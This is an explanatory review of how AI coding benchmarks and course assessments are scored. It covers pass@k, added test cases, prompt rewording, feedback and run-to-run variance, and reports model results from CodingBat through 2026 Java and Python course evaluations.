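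By 2026 the strongest models scored near the maximum even with stricter grading. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used HumanEval+, which adds many test cases to HumanEval's problems, and gave each model five attempts per problem. Claude Opus 5 averaged 95.2% per attempt. GPT-5.4 solved 159 of the 164 problems (97.0%) at least once, but only 145 (88.4%) on all five attempts.

Small differences at this level are not informative. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, solved 137 problems in one run and 140 in another.

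Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, applies the term to HumanEval and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the problems. HumanEval scores of around 95% support the first claim, but the second is less certain. The five problems that GPT-5.4 never solved may be faulty, but the 14 that it solved on only some attempts are evidently solvable. Unclear wording, the model's own mistakes or both might have contributed to the failed attempts on those 14.

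*Vibe Coding* also puts frontier models at 95% or more on MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python tasks that Google published in 2021. Its recent figures are estimates, though, and published scores are lower. GPT-4o scored 87.3% in Raihan and colleagues' study, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports between 65% and 70% for three models from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Claude 4 families on 257 of the tasks. GPT-5 scored 58.0% on MBPP in the study where it solved 95.7% of HumanEval.

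GPT-5 was probably not worse at short Python tasks than the older GPT-4o. In the same study, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 57.2% on MBPP, almost the same as GPT-5, but nearly 18 points lower than GPT-5 on HumanEval. When a weak model and a strong one both score just below 60%, the tasks, their presentation or the tests are a more likely cause than the models' ability, so a low score on easy problems can be as misleading as a high one.

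Newer models still score lower when problems are harder. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* also includes MHPP, a set of 210 handwritten Python problems. Their descriptions average 168 words, their solutions are about 15 lines long, and their algorithms are more complex than those in HumanEval. GPT-5 solved 57.1% of them with the same plain prompt. Its 95.7% on HumanEval therefore did not predict how it would do on longer tasks, just as GPT-4's 94.4% on CodingBat did not predict its results on APPS.

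### The scores side by side

The table lists the main results with the rule behind each score.

| Problem source | Model | Date | Grading rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodingBat, 72 practice tasks | GPT-4 | 2023 | First program, all tests | 94.4% |
| CodingBat, 72 practice tasks | GPT-3.5 | 2023 | First program, all tests | 95.8% |
| APPS, 974 "introductory" problems, largely from contest sites | GPT-4 | September 2023 | One program, all tests (up to 25) | 62.9% |
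| LeetCode, 41 easy problems | GPT-4 | 2023 | Problems solved | 76% |
| Kattis, 127 problems across all difficulty levels | GPT-3.5 | Spring 2023 | One program, all tests | 15% |
| FalconCode, all 385 course problems | GPT-4 | 2023 | One program, average test score | 45.4% |
| FalconCode, 236 problems after cleaning | GPT-4 | 2023 | One program, average test score | 74.1% |
| FalconCode, 236 problems after cleaning | GPT-4 | 2023 | One program, full marks | 67% |
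| FalconCode, 236 problems after cleaning | GPT-4 | 2023 | Average test score, with structure and library errors forgiven | 86.8% |
| HumanEval, 164 problems written for testing models | GPT-4 (base model) | 2023 | One program, all tests | 67.0% |
| HumanEval | GPT-4o | 2025 | One program, all tests | 90.3% |
| HumanEval | GPT-5 | December 2025 | One program, all tests | 95.7% |
| HumanEval+, the same problems with more tests | Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | All tests, average over five attempts | 95.2% |
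| CSEPrompts 2.0, 118 problems from practice sites | GPT-4o | 2025 | One program, all tests | 93.2% |
| CSEPrompts 2.0, 101 problems from online courses | GPT-4o | 2025 | One program, all tests | 83.2% |

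## Setting the prompt, the number of attempts and the grading rule

The choice of problems explains only part of the spread in published scores. The evaluator also decides what text to send the model, how many programs to accept, what to send back after a failure and which tests a program must pass. Each of these choices can change a score by about ten percentage points, and some change it by much more.

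### Rewording the problem

In *Conversing with Copilot*, Denny, Kumar and Giacaman (2022) tested GitHub Copilot on all 166 Python programming problems on CodeCheck, a practice site with an autograder. They pasted in each problem statement unchanged and ran the program Copilot suggested, which solved 79 problems (47.6%). For each of the other 87, they looked at the failing test cases, deleted the code and added comments to the statement. They repeated this until a program passed or they could think of no obvious clarification, and they never edited the code themselves. Copilot solved another 53 problems this way, for a total of 132 (79.5%).

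One of the 53 problems asks for the average length of the strings in a list that contain a given string `s`. Copilot's first program counted the matching strings correctly but multiplied the count by the length of `s`. The researchers added three lines to the problem statement, telling Copilot to count the strings that contain `s`, add up their lengths, and divide the total by the count. Copilot then wrote a program that passed.

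Those three lines are the solution in English, and a student who can write them has done most of the thinking the exercise requires. Denny and colleagues found that additions like these, which resembled a program written in ordinary language, tended to work best. The 79.5% therefore measures Copilot together with an experienced programmer who can interpret failed tests, while the 47.6% measures Copilot alone.

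Some of the rewording corrected errors in the problem statement rather than giving away the method. One statement required a list of length n that repeats the numbers from 0 to k − 1, but the tests required n full repetitions. For n = 2 and k = 3, the list would have two numbers according to the statement and six according to the tests. Copilot solved the problem after a comment was added explaining what the tests required.

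Each rewording also gave Copilot another attempt. When the researchers returned to some problems several weeks later, Copilot suggested different code, so resubmitting the original statement might have solved a few of the 53. The researchers did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new wording.

Beginners are less successful at describing problems to a model. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gave 80 students who had completed one semester of Python eight problems each from a set of 48. Codex had solved every problem from an expert's description. The students saw only the function's name, its inputs and the test cases, and had to write the description themselves. Their first description worked in 187 of 637 cases (29%), and further tries raised the total to 372 (58%). They had a harder job than Denny and colleagues, who started from a finished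 statement, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the students' results show how much a score can depend on who writes the prompt.

In *Explaining Code with a Purpose*, Denny, Prather and colleagues (2024) found a similar dependence in a course with 889 students. The students described a short function in words, and a language model generated code from the description. Descriptions that contained a misconception almost always led to incorrect code.

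The two Copilot figures are easily confused. *Thrilled by Your Progress!* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) lists "79% on the CodeCheck repository" among success rates for generated code, without mentioning there that people had reworded many of the problems.

Using the same instruction for every problem avoids this drawback. In a trial run on APPS, Prather and colleagues left out their instruction about input statements and functions, and many tests failed because the model returned a function. The instruction describes the format the grader needs, which students would know from their course, and gives no help with any particular problem.

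### Counting attempts with pass@k

Researchers usually report results from several attempts as pass@k, which Chen and colleagues estimate by generating n programs for each problem and counting the number c that pass every test case. The estimate for one problem is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k programs that contain no correct program, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

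Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and six are correct, so n = 10 and c = 6. For k = 1, four of the ten programs are wrong, so the estimate is 1 − 4/10 = 0.60. For k = 3, four of the 120 possible sets of three programs contain no correct program, so the estimate is 1 − 4/120, or about 0.97. For k = 5, the estimate is 1, because any five of the ten programs include a correct one.

Chen and colleagues warn against using the observed success rate, 0.6, to calculate 1 − (1 − 0.6)³ = 0.94, because this simpler method is biased. For example, a model that is right half the time and gets two attempts has a true pass@2 of 0.75. If an evaluator generates two programs, both will be wrong a quarter of the time, exactly one will be right half the time, and both will be right a quarter of the time. The simpler method gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these three cases, for a weighted average of 0.625.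 The formula above gives 0, 1 and 1, for the correct average of 0.75.

The number of attempts, k, can matter more than the choice of model. The largest Codex model's score on HumanEval rose from 28.8% for k = 1 to 46.8% for k = 10 and 72.3% for k = 100.

Someone still has to find the correct program among the hundred. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best program. They also tried selecting a program without the tests, using a version of Codex further trained on correct functions. This model solved 37.7% of the problems with a single program and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose from 100. When they instead chose the program with the highest average token probability, it solved 44.5%, which preserved only about a sixth of the gain from extra attempts.

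A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k programs are correct. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes it as a measure of reliability. In the example with six correct programs out of ten, 20 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only correct programs, so pass^3 is about 0.17, compared with 0.97 for at least one correct program in three.

Even models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in reliability. One model might solve half the problems every time and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per problem, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%.

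Reports should also give n, the number of programs generated per problem, which varies even when k is 1. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that StarCoder's developers generated 200 programs per problem for open models but 20 for models they reached through a company's interface. A smaller n does not bias the estimate, but it makes the estimate vary more by chance.

### Feedback between attempts

In many studies the model receives feedback between attempts, so the later attempts are not independent. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to solve programming exercises*, Piccolo, Denny and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 184 Python exercises from an introductory bioinformatics course at Brigham Young University. The model solved 139 (75.5%) at the first attempt, 166 (90.2%) within three attempts and 179 (97.3%) within seven. The other five remained unsolved after ten attempts, the maximum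 allowed.

The researchers took the role of a naive programmer who wants working code but cannot say much about it. They recorded 151 interactions after failed attempts:

| Interaction | Times |
|---|---|
| Pointed out a logic error | 44 |
| Repeated the original prompt | 30 |
| Described a crash | 26 |
| Described a formatting problem | 21 |
| Asked the model to try again | 12 |
| Sent a modified prompt | 11 |
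| Suggested a small change to the code | 7 |

In 42 of these interactions, the model received little information beyond the fact that it had failed, so they are close to plain repeated attempts. Another 18 gave more help, through a modified prompt or a suggestion about the code, which is closer to what Denny and colleagues did with Copilot. The 97.3% figure combines all these kinds of help. A comparison with ten fresh attempts per exercise, without feedback, would have shown how much the feedback contributed.

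The feedback came from an instructor with 25 years of programming experience. Piccolo and colleagues acknowledge that other users would have interacted differently with the model, and real beginners might have described problems less precisely. Results also depend on the model. Google's Bard, tested in the same way on 66 of the exercises, solved 50.0% at the first attempt and only 68.2% within ten.

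The prompts also included the test inputs and, for all but the five exercises with image output, the expected outputs. This gave the model more information than Copilot had when it received only the CodeCheck problem statement. The 75.5% is a first-attempt rate, but it is comparable only with results from evaluations that give the model as much information.

An evaluator can keep human judgement out of the feedback by sending only the autograder's output back to the model, as Savelka and colleagues did when they tested GPT-4 on whole courses.

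### Tests that accept wrong programs

With too few test cases, a wrong program can pass, as in the near_ten example. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how often this happened on HumanEval. Their system, EvalPlus, adds test cases in several steps:

1. ChatGPT receives the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and suggests about 30 new inputs meant to be difficult.
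2. A program makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, to produce about 1,000 more.
3. Hand-written checks, which 83 of the 164 problems have, discard inputs that the problem does not allow.
4. The reference solution runs on each remaining input, and its output becomes the required one.

The resulting test, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 test cases per problem, compared with 9.6 by the same count in the original. Nearly all the scores fell:

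| Model | Original test cases | With added test cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

GPT-4 solved 145 problems under the original tests and 125 once more tests were added, so about one in seven of its apparently correct programs failed the added tests. Its score of 88.4% on the original tests is far above the 67.0% that OpenAI reported for the base model.

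One problem asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted them to a set, a Python collection that does not preserve order. The numbers happened to come out in the right order with the original inputs, but not with the added input `[6, 8, 1]` for both lists.

The added tests also changed some rankings. The two CodeLlama models, which are open models trained further for programming, moved ahead of ChatGPT. But one of them, WizardCoder, leads ChatGPT by only two problems, which is too few to show that it is the better model.

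Choosing tests well matters more than having many of them. Liu and colleagues also built a version with only 16 test cases per problem, chosen partly because other models' wrong programs had failed them. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, almost as low as with the full set. CodeCheck has about five test cases per problem, and Denny and colleagues describe a wrong program that passed them. It was supposed to move negative numbers to the front of a list and positive ones to the back, but it treated 0 as positive.

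Researchers still use EvalPlus with newer models. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) adopted it for a study that included GPT-5 because the original HumanEval and MBPP tests let some wrong programs pass. For MBPP, EvalPlus raises the average number of tests per problem from 3 to 105. The scores of around 95% that the strongest models reached on HumanEval+ in 2026 should therefore be compared with GPT-4's 76.2% on HumanEval+, not its 88.4% on the original HumanEval.

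### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also require something that the instructions do not mention. In the CodeCheck problem with the wrong list length, for example, a program that followed the instructions exactly would fail. Prather and colleagues warn that such tests make models look worse than they are.

Adding test cases can penalise a model for failing to guess behaviour that the problem statement leaves open. For example, the CodeCheck problem about average string length does not specify what to return when no string contains `s`, and Copilot's accepted program divides by zero in that case. An extra test would catch this real weakness, but it would also require an answer that the statement does not give. EvalPlus uses hand-written checks to exclude inputs like this.

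Reference solutions can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December because it lacked brackets around two conditions joined by "or". None of the original test cases revealed the error, but an automatically generated test that took its expected answers from this solution would have failed every correct program. They rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

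It is harder to decide how to grade output in the wrong format. In the bioinformatics course, the autograder required an exact match. On 17 exercises, the model at some point wrote code with the right logic but the wrong output, such as "Number of worms in the last box: 5" instead of "5". If all 17 had counted as solved from the start, the first-attempt rate would have been at most 85% instead of 75.5%. Whether they should count depends on whether the prompt showed the required format. If it did, the model made a mistake, although a trivial one. Otherwise the test is at fault.

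In their APPS runs, Prather and colleagues found that some outputs failed only because two systems end lines with different invisible characters. They corrected the comparison for every program, which is fairer than repairing individual answers by hand.

### Partial credit

The share of test cases passed is nearly always higher than the share of problems fully solved. On the introductory APPS problems, GPT-4 passed 72.2% of test cases and fully solved 62.9% of problems.

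A program can earn partial credit without doing anything useful. On the three example test cases for near_ten, a program that ignores its input and always returns True passes two, or 67%. With a different mix of inputs, the same program could pass almost all of the tests or almost none.

Chen and colleagues avoided this partial-credit measure. They explain that the APPS paper reported it only because the models of 2021 fully solved so few problems that it was hard to compare them on the stricter figure. Partial credit is sensible for estimating a student's mark in a course that awards it, but the share of programs that pass every test is the relevant figure for the claim that a model solves introductory problems.

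### Temperature and repeated runs

Most models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperatures near 0, the model almost always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures make it more likely to pick less probable ones.

The best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For a mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs, which are more likely to include a correct one. Prather and colleagues used 0.9 when they repeated the Codex exams with GPT-4, and 0 on APPS. A temperature of 0.9 suits an experiment with up to ten attempts, but it may have lowered the first-attempt rate. Liu and colleagues tried four temperatures for most models and reported the best result for each k, which slightly inflates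 the scores compared with using a single temperature chosen in advance.

Because of this randomness, results on individual problems can change completely from one run to the next. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent ChatGPT the same request five times for each of 829 problems at its default temperature of 1. On 39.6% of the HumanEval problems, one of the five programs passed every test case and another passed none. Only 21.1% of the 76 papers they reviewed had accounted for this kind of variation.

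A temperature of 0 reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (2023) recommends it for single programs, but reports that results still varied when ChatGPT repaired its code over several rounds. The code can vary without changing the score. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions in each experiment at temperature 0, and all of them were correct.

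For a whole test, the limited number of problems is often a bigger source of uncertainty than randomness between runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 recent LeetCode problems, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. They express the variance of a score, the square of its typical error, as:

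(B + W/R) / N

N is the number of problems and R the number of runs on each. B measures how much the model's success rate differs between problems, and W how much its results vary between runs of the same problem. More runs reduce only the W/R term. For the median model, an unlimited number of runs would narrow the confidence interval by 14% compared with a single run, while doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%. At higher temperatures, W is larger, so adding runs would become more useful relative to adding problems.

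Zhou and colleagues found that treating five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 separate problems gives an interval only about half as wide as it should be for predicting results on new problems. With suitable intervals, they could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking. They recommend doing two or three runs to measure the variation and using the rest of the budget to test more problems.

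### What a report has to state

Two figures are comparable only if a reader can check that they were produced under similar conditions. A report therefore has to state:

- where the problems came from, how many there were, and which ones the researchers left out and why, including any they removed after seeing the results;
- the exact model version and the dates of the runs;
- the full prompt, with an example, and whether it included test cases or starter code;
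- any rewording of individual problems, who did it and whether they had seen the failed tests;
- the temperature and other settings, or a note that the model does not let users set them, as with OpenAI's o4-mini;
- the number of programs generated per problem, the value of k, and whether the researchers stopped at the first success;
- what feedback the model received, from whom and for how many rounds, with the first-attempt rate given separately;
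- any repairs to the output, and whether the same rule applied to every program;
- the number and source of the test cases, how strictly the grader compared outputs, and the time limit;
- whether the score is the share of problems fully solved or the share of test cases passed;
- the number of problems solved and the total, with a confidence interval and the variation between runs.

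## Testing a model on whole courses

Most of the problems discussed so far require one short program. Students in a first course also have to work out what a piece of code prints, answer questions about concepts, find bugs and complete projects that take several days. Even the exams on which Codex ranked 17th among the students consisted entirely of program-writing questions.

In 2023 Savelka and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the assessments of three complete Python courses. It answered about 84% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On the projects it earned 71.7% of the points with its first submissions and 83.4% after feedback from an autograder. These scores are well below the 94.4% GPT-4 scored on CodingBat.

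### The three courses

*Python Essentials 1* takes complete beginners as far as functions and dictionaries. *Python Essentials 2* continues with modules, file processing and classes (templates for objects that combine data with functions). Both courses assess students only with multiple-choice questions, 149 in the first and 148 in the second. The third course, *Practical Programming with Python*, has another 233 questions, but most of its grade comes from eight projects worth 95 points each.

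The same group had already tested GPT-3.5 on this material. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?*, Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the model would have failed all three courses.

GPT-4 gave one answer to each question at temperature 0, and a partly correct answer counted as wrong. For the projects, the researchers entered the instructions one task at a time, together with any starter code. If a task was too long for the model, they cut passages it was unlikely to need or split the task into smaller activities. GPT-4 therefore never had to plan a whole project, which made its job somewhat easier than the students'. The researchers gave it no other help except the autograder's feedback, which they sent back until the program earned full marks or GPT-4 returned the same program again.

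### Questions that require reading code

Many of the multiple-choice questions show a few lines of Python and ask what they do. One asks how often this program prints X:

```python
for i in range(1, 7):
    for j in range(2, 6):
        print('X')
```

The outer loop runs six times and the inner loop runs four times on each pass, so the answer is 24. A student who can write loops may still get this wrong, for example by forgetting that `range(1, 7)` stops at 6.

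GPT-4 did worse on questions with code than on questions without it:

| Type of question | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Is this true or false? | 23 of 25 (92%) | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Which statement is true, or false? | 35 of 44 (80%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| Complete the statement | 56 of 56 (100%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |
| Fill in the missing code | – | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| What does this code print? | – | 86 of 110 (78%) |
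| Other | 43 of 47 (91%) | 139 of 159 (87%) |
| All | 157 of 172 (91%) | 291 of 358 (81%) |

The total is 448 of 530, or 84.5%. The paper's text gives 446 (84.1%), but the results for the individual courses also add up to 448.

GPT-4 did worst on true-or-false questions about code, scoring 57% where guessing would give 50%. There were only 23 of these questions, so the confidence interval runs from about 37% to 74%, and the answers may have been no better than guesses. GPT-4 did best when completing a sentence or a piece of code, which is close to what language models learn to do in training.

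Savelka and colleagues looked through the 67 wrong answers to questions with code and sorted them by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Questions |
|---|---|
| The answer required several steps of reasoning | 19 |
| GPT-4 gave inconsistent or contradictory answers | 14 |
| GPT-4 went by the apparent purpose of the code | 13 |
| The question was ambiguous | 13 |
| GPT-4 answered correctly at a higher temperature | 8 |

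One multi-step question makes two replacements in the same sentence, one after the other. Python's `replace` changes every match in a text. GPT-4 explained this correctly when the researchers asked about that step alone, but in the full question it treated the second replacement as if it changed only the first match.

In another question, the program calculates a result, but the last line, which would print it, is a comment, so Python ignores it. GPT-4 answered as if the program printed the result. Guessing what a programmer meant helps with a badly worded exercise, but it leads to mistakes when the question is about what faulty code does.

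If all 13 ambiguous questions counted as correct, GPT-4's score on questions with code would rise to 85%, still below its 91% on questions without code. Savelka and colleagues add that the questions with code may simply be harder. They report no student results for the individual questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the code itself.

A student needs at least 70% on each of five tests to pass either *Python Essentials* course. GPT-4 passed all ten tests, and its lowest score was 77.1%, on the final test for beginners. GPT-3.5 had passed only four. Both models scored higher on the intermediate course than on the beginners' course. GPT-4 scored 89.6% on the intermediate tests and 85.0% on the beginners' tests, and GPT-3.5 scored 67.9% and 56.1%. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the models did worse as the material became more advanced.

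### Projects on loops and on databases

The projects show more clearly that GPT-4's scores did not follow the order in which students learn the material:

| Project | First submission (of 95) | After feedback (of 95) | Resubmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Types, variables, functions | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 2. Loops, conditions, strings, printing | 56 | 68 | 12 |
| 3. Lists, sets, dictionaries | 95 | 95 | 0 |
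| 4. Classes and objects | 93 | 95 | 1 |
| 5. Debugging, testing, packaging | 14 | 42 | 34 |
| 6. Files and databases | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 7. Web pages and office documents | 53 | 75 | 6 |
| 8. Data analysis | 44 | 69 | 3 |
| Total (of 760) | 545 (71.7%) | 634 (83.4%) | 56 |

Loops come in the second project, long before classes and databases, yet GPT-4 at first lost 39 points on the second project and only two on the fourth and sixth combined. A student who could store and query data in two kinds of database would be unlikely to struggle with loops. However, the order of a course is only a rough guide to difficulty, and Savelka and colleagues do not give students' scores for comparison.

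GPT-4 lost 39 points, 29 of them on a single task that combined loops with elaborate printing, but it did not struggle with loops in general. It earned 6 of 35 points on that task at first, and eleven resubmissions raised its score to 18. It got full marks on the project's tasks for conditions and for reading and writing files.

GPT-3.5 had its lowest scores on the same four projects: 40 points on loops and printing, 4 on debugging, 20 on web pages and office documents, and 11 on data analysis. GPT-4 scored higher on all four, but the order of difficulty was much the same for both models.

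### Formatting, missing files and missing tools

GPT-4 lost some of its points on exact formatting. When the autograder reported a missing space between a vertical bar and a number in a printed table, GPT-4 could not correct it. It had similar trouble with rules about the layout of the code itself. It shortened its lines to meet a limit of 100 characters, but under a stricter limit of 79 it left one line at 81 because it did not split a long piece of quoted text across two lines, as Python allows. The task on code style was worth 28 points, of which GPT-4 earned none at first and 14 after 23 resubmissions.

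Missing files also caused failures. Some tasks came with a data file too large for GPT-4, which could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its answer. Students could open the file and see how the data were arranged, while GPT-4 had only the instructions. When the researchers showed it a few sample records and the expected output, it wrote a correct program. Similar failures occurred on FalconCode, where the model also lacked files that students had.

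The debugging project required tools that GPT-4 could not run. Two of the project's tasks, worth 24 points, involved moving files or typing commands in a terminal. The researchers did not attempt them, so they counted as zero. If these tasks were excluded, GPT-4's final score would be 59% on this project and 86.1% on all eight. Other tasks were possible without the tools but harder. In the testing task, for example, students wrote tests for a program and could see which lines their tests had missed. GPT-4 received only the percentage of the program that its tests covered.

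These three causes do not account for every lost point. On a task about Excel files, GPT-4 stayed at 5 of 25 points after four resubmissions, and the paper does not say why.

Feedback helped most when it identified a specific mistake. In one example, a program stored the number of pages in a book as text, and the autograder reported that the value should be a whole number. The next version fixed this and the same mistake in a second number, which the feedback had not mentioned. Feedback on the book's rating then led to a third correction. On a task about Word documents, one round of feedback raised GPT-4's score from 0 to the full 20 points. In the debugging project, 34 resubmissions gained only 28 points, compared with 61 points from 22 resubmissions on the other projects.

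### Would GPT-4 have passed?

Savelka and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could pass all three courses, provided that the project course has no minimum score for each project. Their earlier paper describes a version of that course with a similar rule. Students needed 75% overall and at least 70% in each of the eight units. Each unit's project counted for 80% and its test for 20%, and students could add five points to each project by writing about what they had learned.

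Under those rules, and with full marks for the written reflections, GPT-4's final scores give an overall mark of about 83%. But it would have failed two units:

- debugging, testing and packaging: 0.8 × (42 + 5) + 0.2 × 100 = 57.6%
- data analysis: 0.8 × (69 + 5) + 0.2 × 40 = 67.2%

GPT-4's first submissions alone would have earned about 74% overall, just short of the pass mark. According to the later paper, the course has no fixed grading scheme, so GPT-4 might have passed one version and failed another with the same work.

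Savelka and colleagues think GPT-4 had probably not seen the assessments in training, because they are not in any public data set. That makes memorisation less likely than on CodingBat but does not rule it out, since students may have posted questions or solutions elsewhere.

### A first course in Spanish

*Assessing ChatGPT's Proficiency in CS1-Level Problem Solving* (2023) reports a much lower score from the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, where about 1,000 students take the introductory Python course each semester. The instructors who wrote it had noticed their students using ChatGPT against the course rules. They gave GPT-3.5 all 125 exercises from the course's autograder, in Spanish, and accepted one program for each. They had expected it to solve about 90%, but it solved 77 (62%).

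The interval around that result runs from about 53% to 70%, far below the 95.8% that the same family of models scored on CodingBat. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the format of the answers might explain it. GPT-3.5 failed 51% of the exercises that required a specific output format, compared with 38% of all exercises.

One exercise asks for a function that receives a restaurant bill and returns the tax (19%), the tip (10%) and the total, separated by commas. The instructions say to round the amounts only when writing the result, but GPT-3.5 rounded them too early. For a bill of 1,002 pesos, the tax is 190.38 and the tip is 100.20, so the total is 1,292.58, which rounds to 1,293. A program that rounds the tax and the tip before adding them gets 1,292. It fails the test case, although its method is otherwise sound.

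Some exercises also banned loops or conditions, which students had not yet learned or were not supposed to use. When the instructors lifted these bans, the share of unsolved exercises fell only from 38% to 35%.

As in the three Python courses, earlier material was not necessarily easier for the model. GPT-3.5 failed 52% of the exercises in the unit on conditions and 33% of those in the next unit, on loops and lists. Instructors' difficulty ratings for the exercises did not predict its failures either.

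The students' results better predicted which exercises GPT-3.5 would fail. On every exercise it failed, fewer than 70% of the students who tried had succeeded, and it tended to fail where students needed many submissions. An instructor may rate an exercise's difficulty by the concepts it requires, but students also have submissions rejected over rounding rules and output formats, the same details the model got wrong.

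The instructors did not run the exercises in English, so the effect of using Spanish is unknown, but it probably was not the main problem. *ChatGPT as a Solver and Grader of Programming Exams written in Spanish* (2024) found that ChatGPT's grades on another exam in Spanish were similar to the average student's. ChatGPT did decently on five of the six questions but failed badly on the one that required a formal description of a data type in algebraic notation. The Colombian figure cannot be applied to GPT-4, which the instructors could not yet access through OpenAI's API.

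### One Java course, tested twice

The best evidence of what has changed since then comes from the Java course at the University of Tartu, where the same researchers used the same tests and exam questions twice. *How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course?* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2025) reported results for ChatGPT-3.5 and Microsoft Copilot, which was based on GPT-4. Lepp and Kaimre published the results for the five newer systems in August 2026. The models in the first paper were from the generation of 2022 and 2023, so the comparison covers more progress than the publication dates suggest.

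Each of the two programming tests requires a complete program with several classes. The figures below are averages over three versions of each test. The exam consists mostly of short questions about code and concepts, and students are not allowed to run code while answering them.

| | Test 1 (of 16) | Test 2 (of 16) | Exam (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, 2025 | 14.65 | 12.13 | 23.82 |
| Copilot, 2025 | 15.85 | 14.87 | 27.13 |
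| ChatGPT-5.2, 2026 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 31.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2026 | 16.00 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2026 | 16.00 | 16.00 | 30.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2026 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.50 |
| Copilot, 2026 | 10.67 | 16.00 | 29.49 |
| Student average | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.90 |

The two averages of 10.67 are due to the two programs that did not compile and scored zero. Such zeros also lower the students' averages. In 2025 ChatGPT-3.5 narrowly beat the student average on the first test, but at least three quarters of the students outscored it on two of the three versions.

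On the exam, ChatGPT moved from the bottom quarter of students in 2025 to the top quarter in 2026. None of the five systems reached the top tenth. Part of the improvement comes from a two-point graphics question that includes pictures. The researchers could not enter it into ChatGPT or Copilot in 2025, so both systems lost the two points. In 2026 they could, and ChatGPT averaged 1.4 points on it, about a fifth of its total gain of 7.2. Copilot gained 1.0 point on the question, out of a total gain of 2.4.

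Results on individual topics show where the rest came from:

| Exam topic | ChatGPT, 2025 | ChatGPT, 2026 | Copilot, 2025 | Copilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings, files and lists | 50% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Class hierarchies | 84% | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| Responding to events, such as mouse clicks | 73% | 98% | 88% | 100% |
| Interfaces and abstract classes | 77% | 89% | 90% | 83% |
| Graphics | Not entered | 70% | Not entered | 50% |

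ChatGPT-3.5 had confused the values of different variables and made mistakes with list positions, though any first course covers both topics. These errors had almost disappeared by 2026. The newer systems also handled stacks, a kind of list in which the last item added is the first to leave. ChatGPT-3.5 and the older Copilot had failed every question about stacks.

Interfaces and abstract classes remained difficult. In Java, an interface lists methods that a class must provide, and an abstract class is an unfinished class that other classes complete. All five systems wrongly answered that an interface cannot contain constants. Three also answered that an abstract class must implement every method of its interface, a mistake both systems had made in 2025. Copilot scored lower on these topics than the year before, but each topic set had only ten questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

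### Which weaknesses remain

Assignments in a typical course no longer reveal any weakness in models' ability to write short programs. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from June 2026, Chen, Eggl and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 24 assignments from three engineering courses at a large public US university. All six scored 100% on the code-writing tasks from the introductory programming course. On that course's multiple-choice questions, five scored 100% and GPT-4o, the oldest, scored 87.5%.

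However, only eight of the 24 assignments came from the introductory course, four of each kind. A perfect score on four tasks is compatible with an underlying success rate as low as 51%. Running six models on the same four tasks makes a lucky result less likely, but it does not show how the models would do on the rest of the course.

The same models did slightly worse on short conceptual questions from a course on numerical methods. A teaching assistant graded the answers without knowing which were from a model. Scores ranged from 87% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 97% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, while every model averaged over 96% on long algorithm-design questions. The Tartu results were similar, with nearly perfect programs and more mistakes on brief questions about what Java allows.

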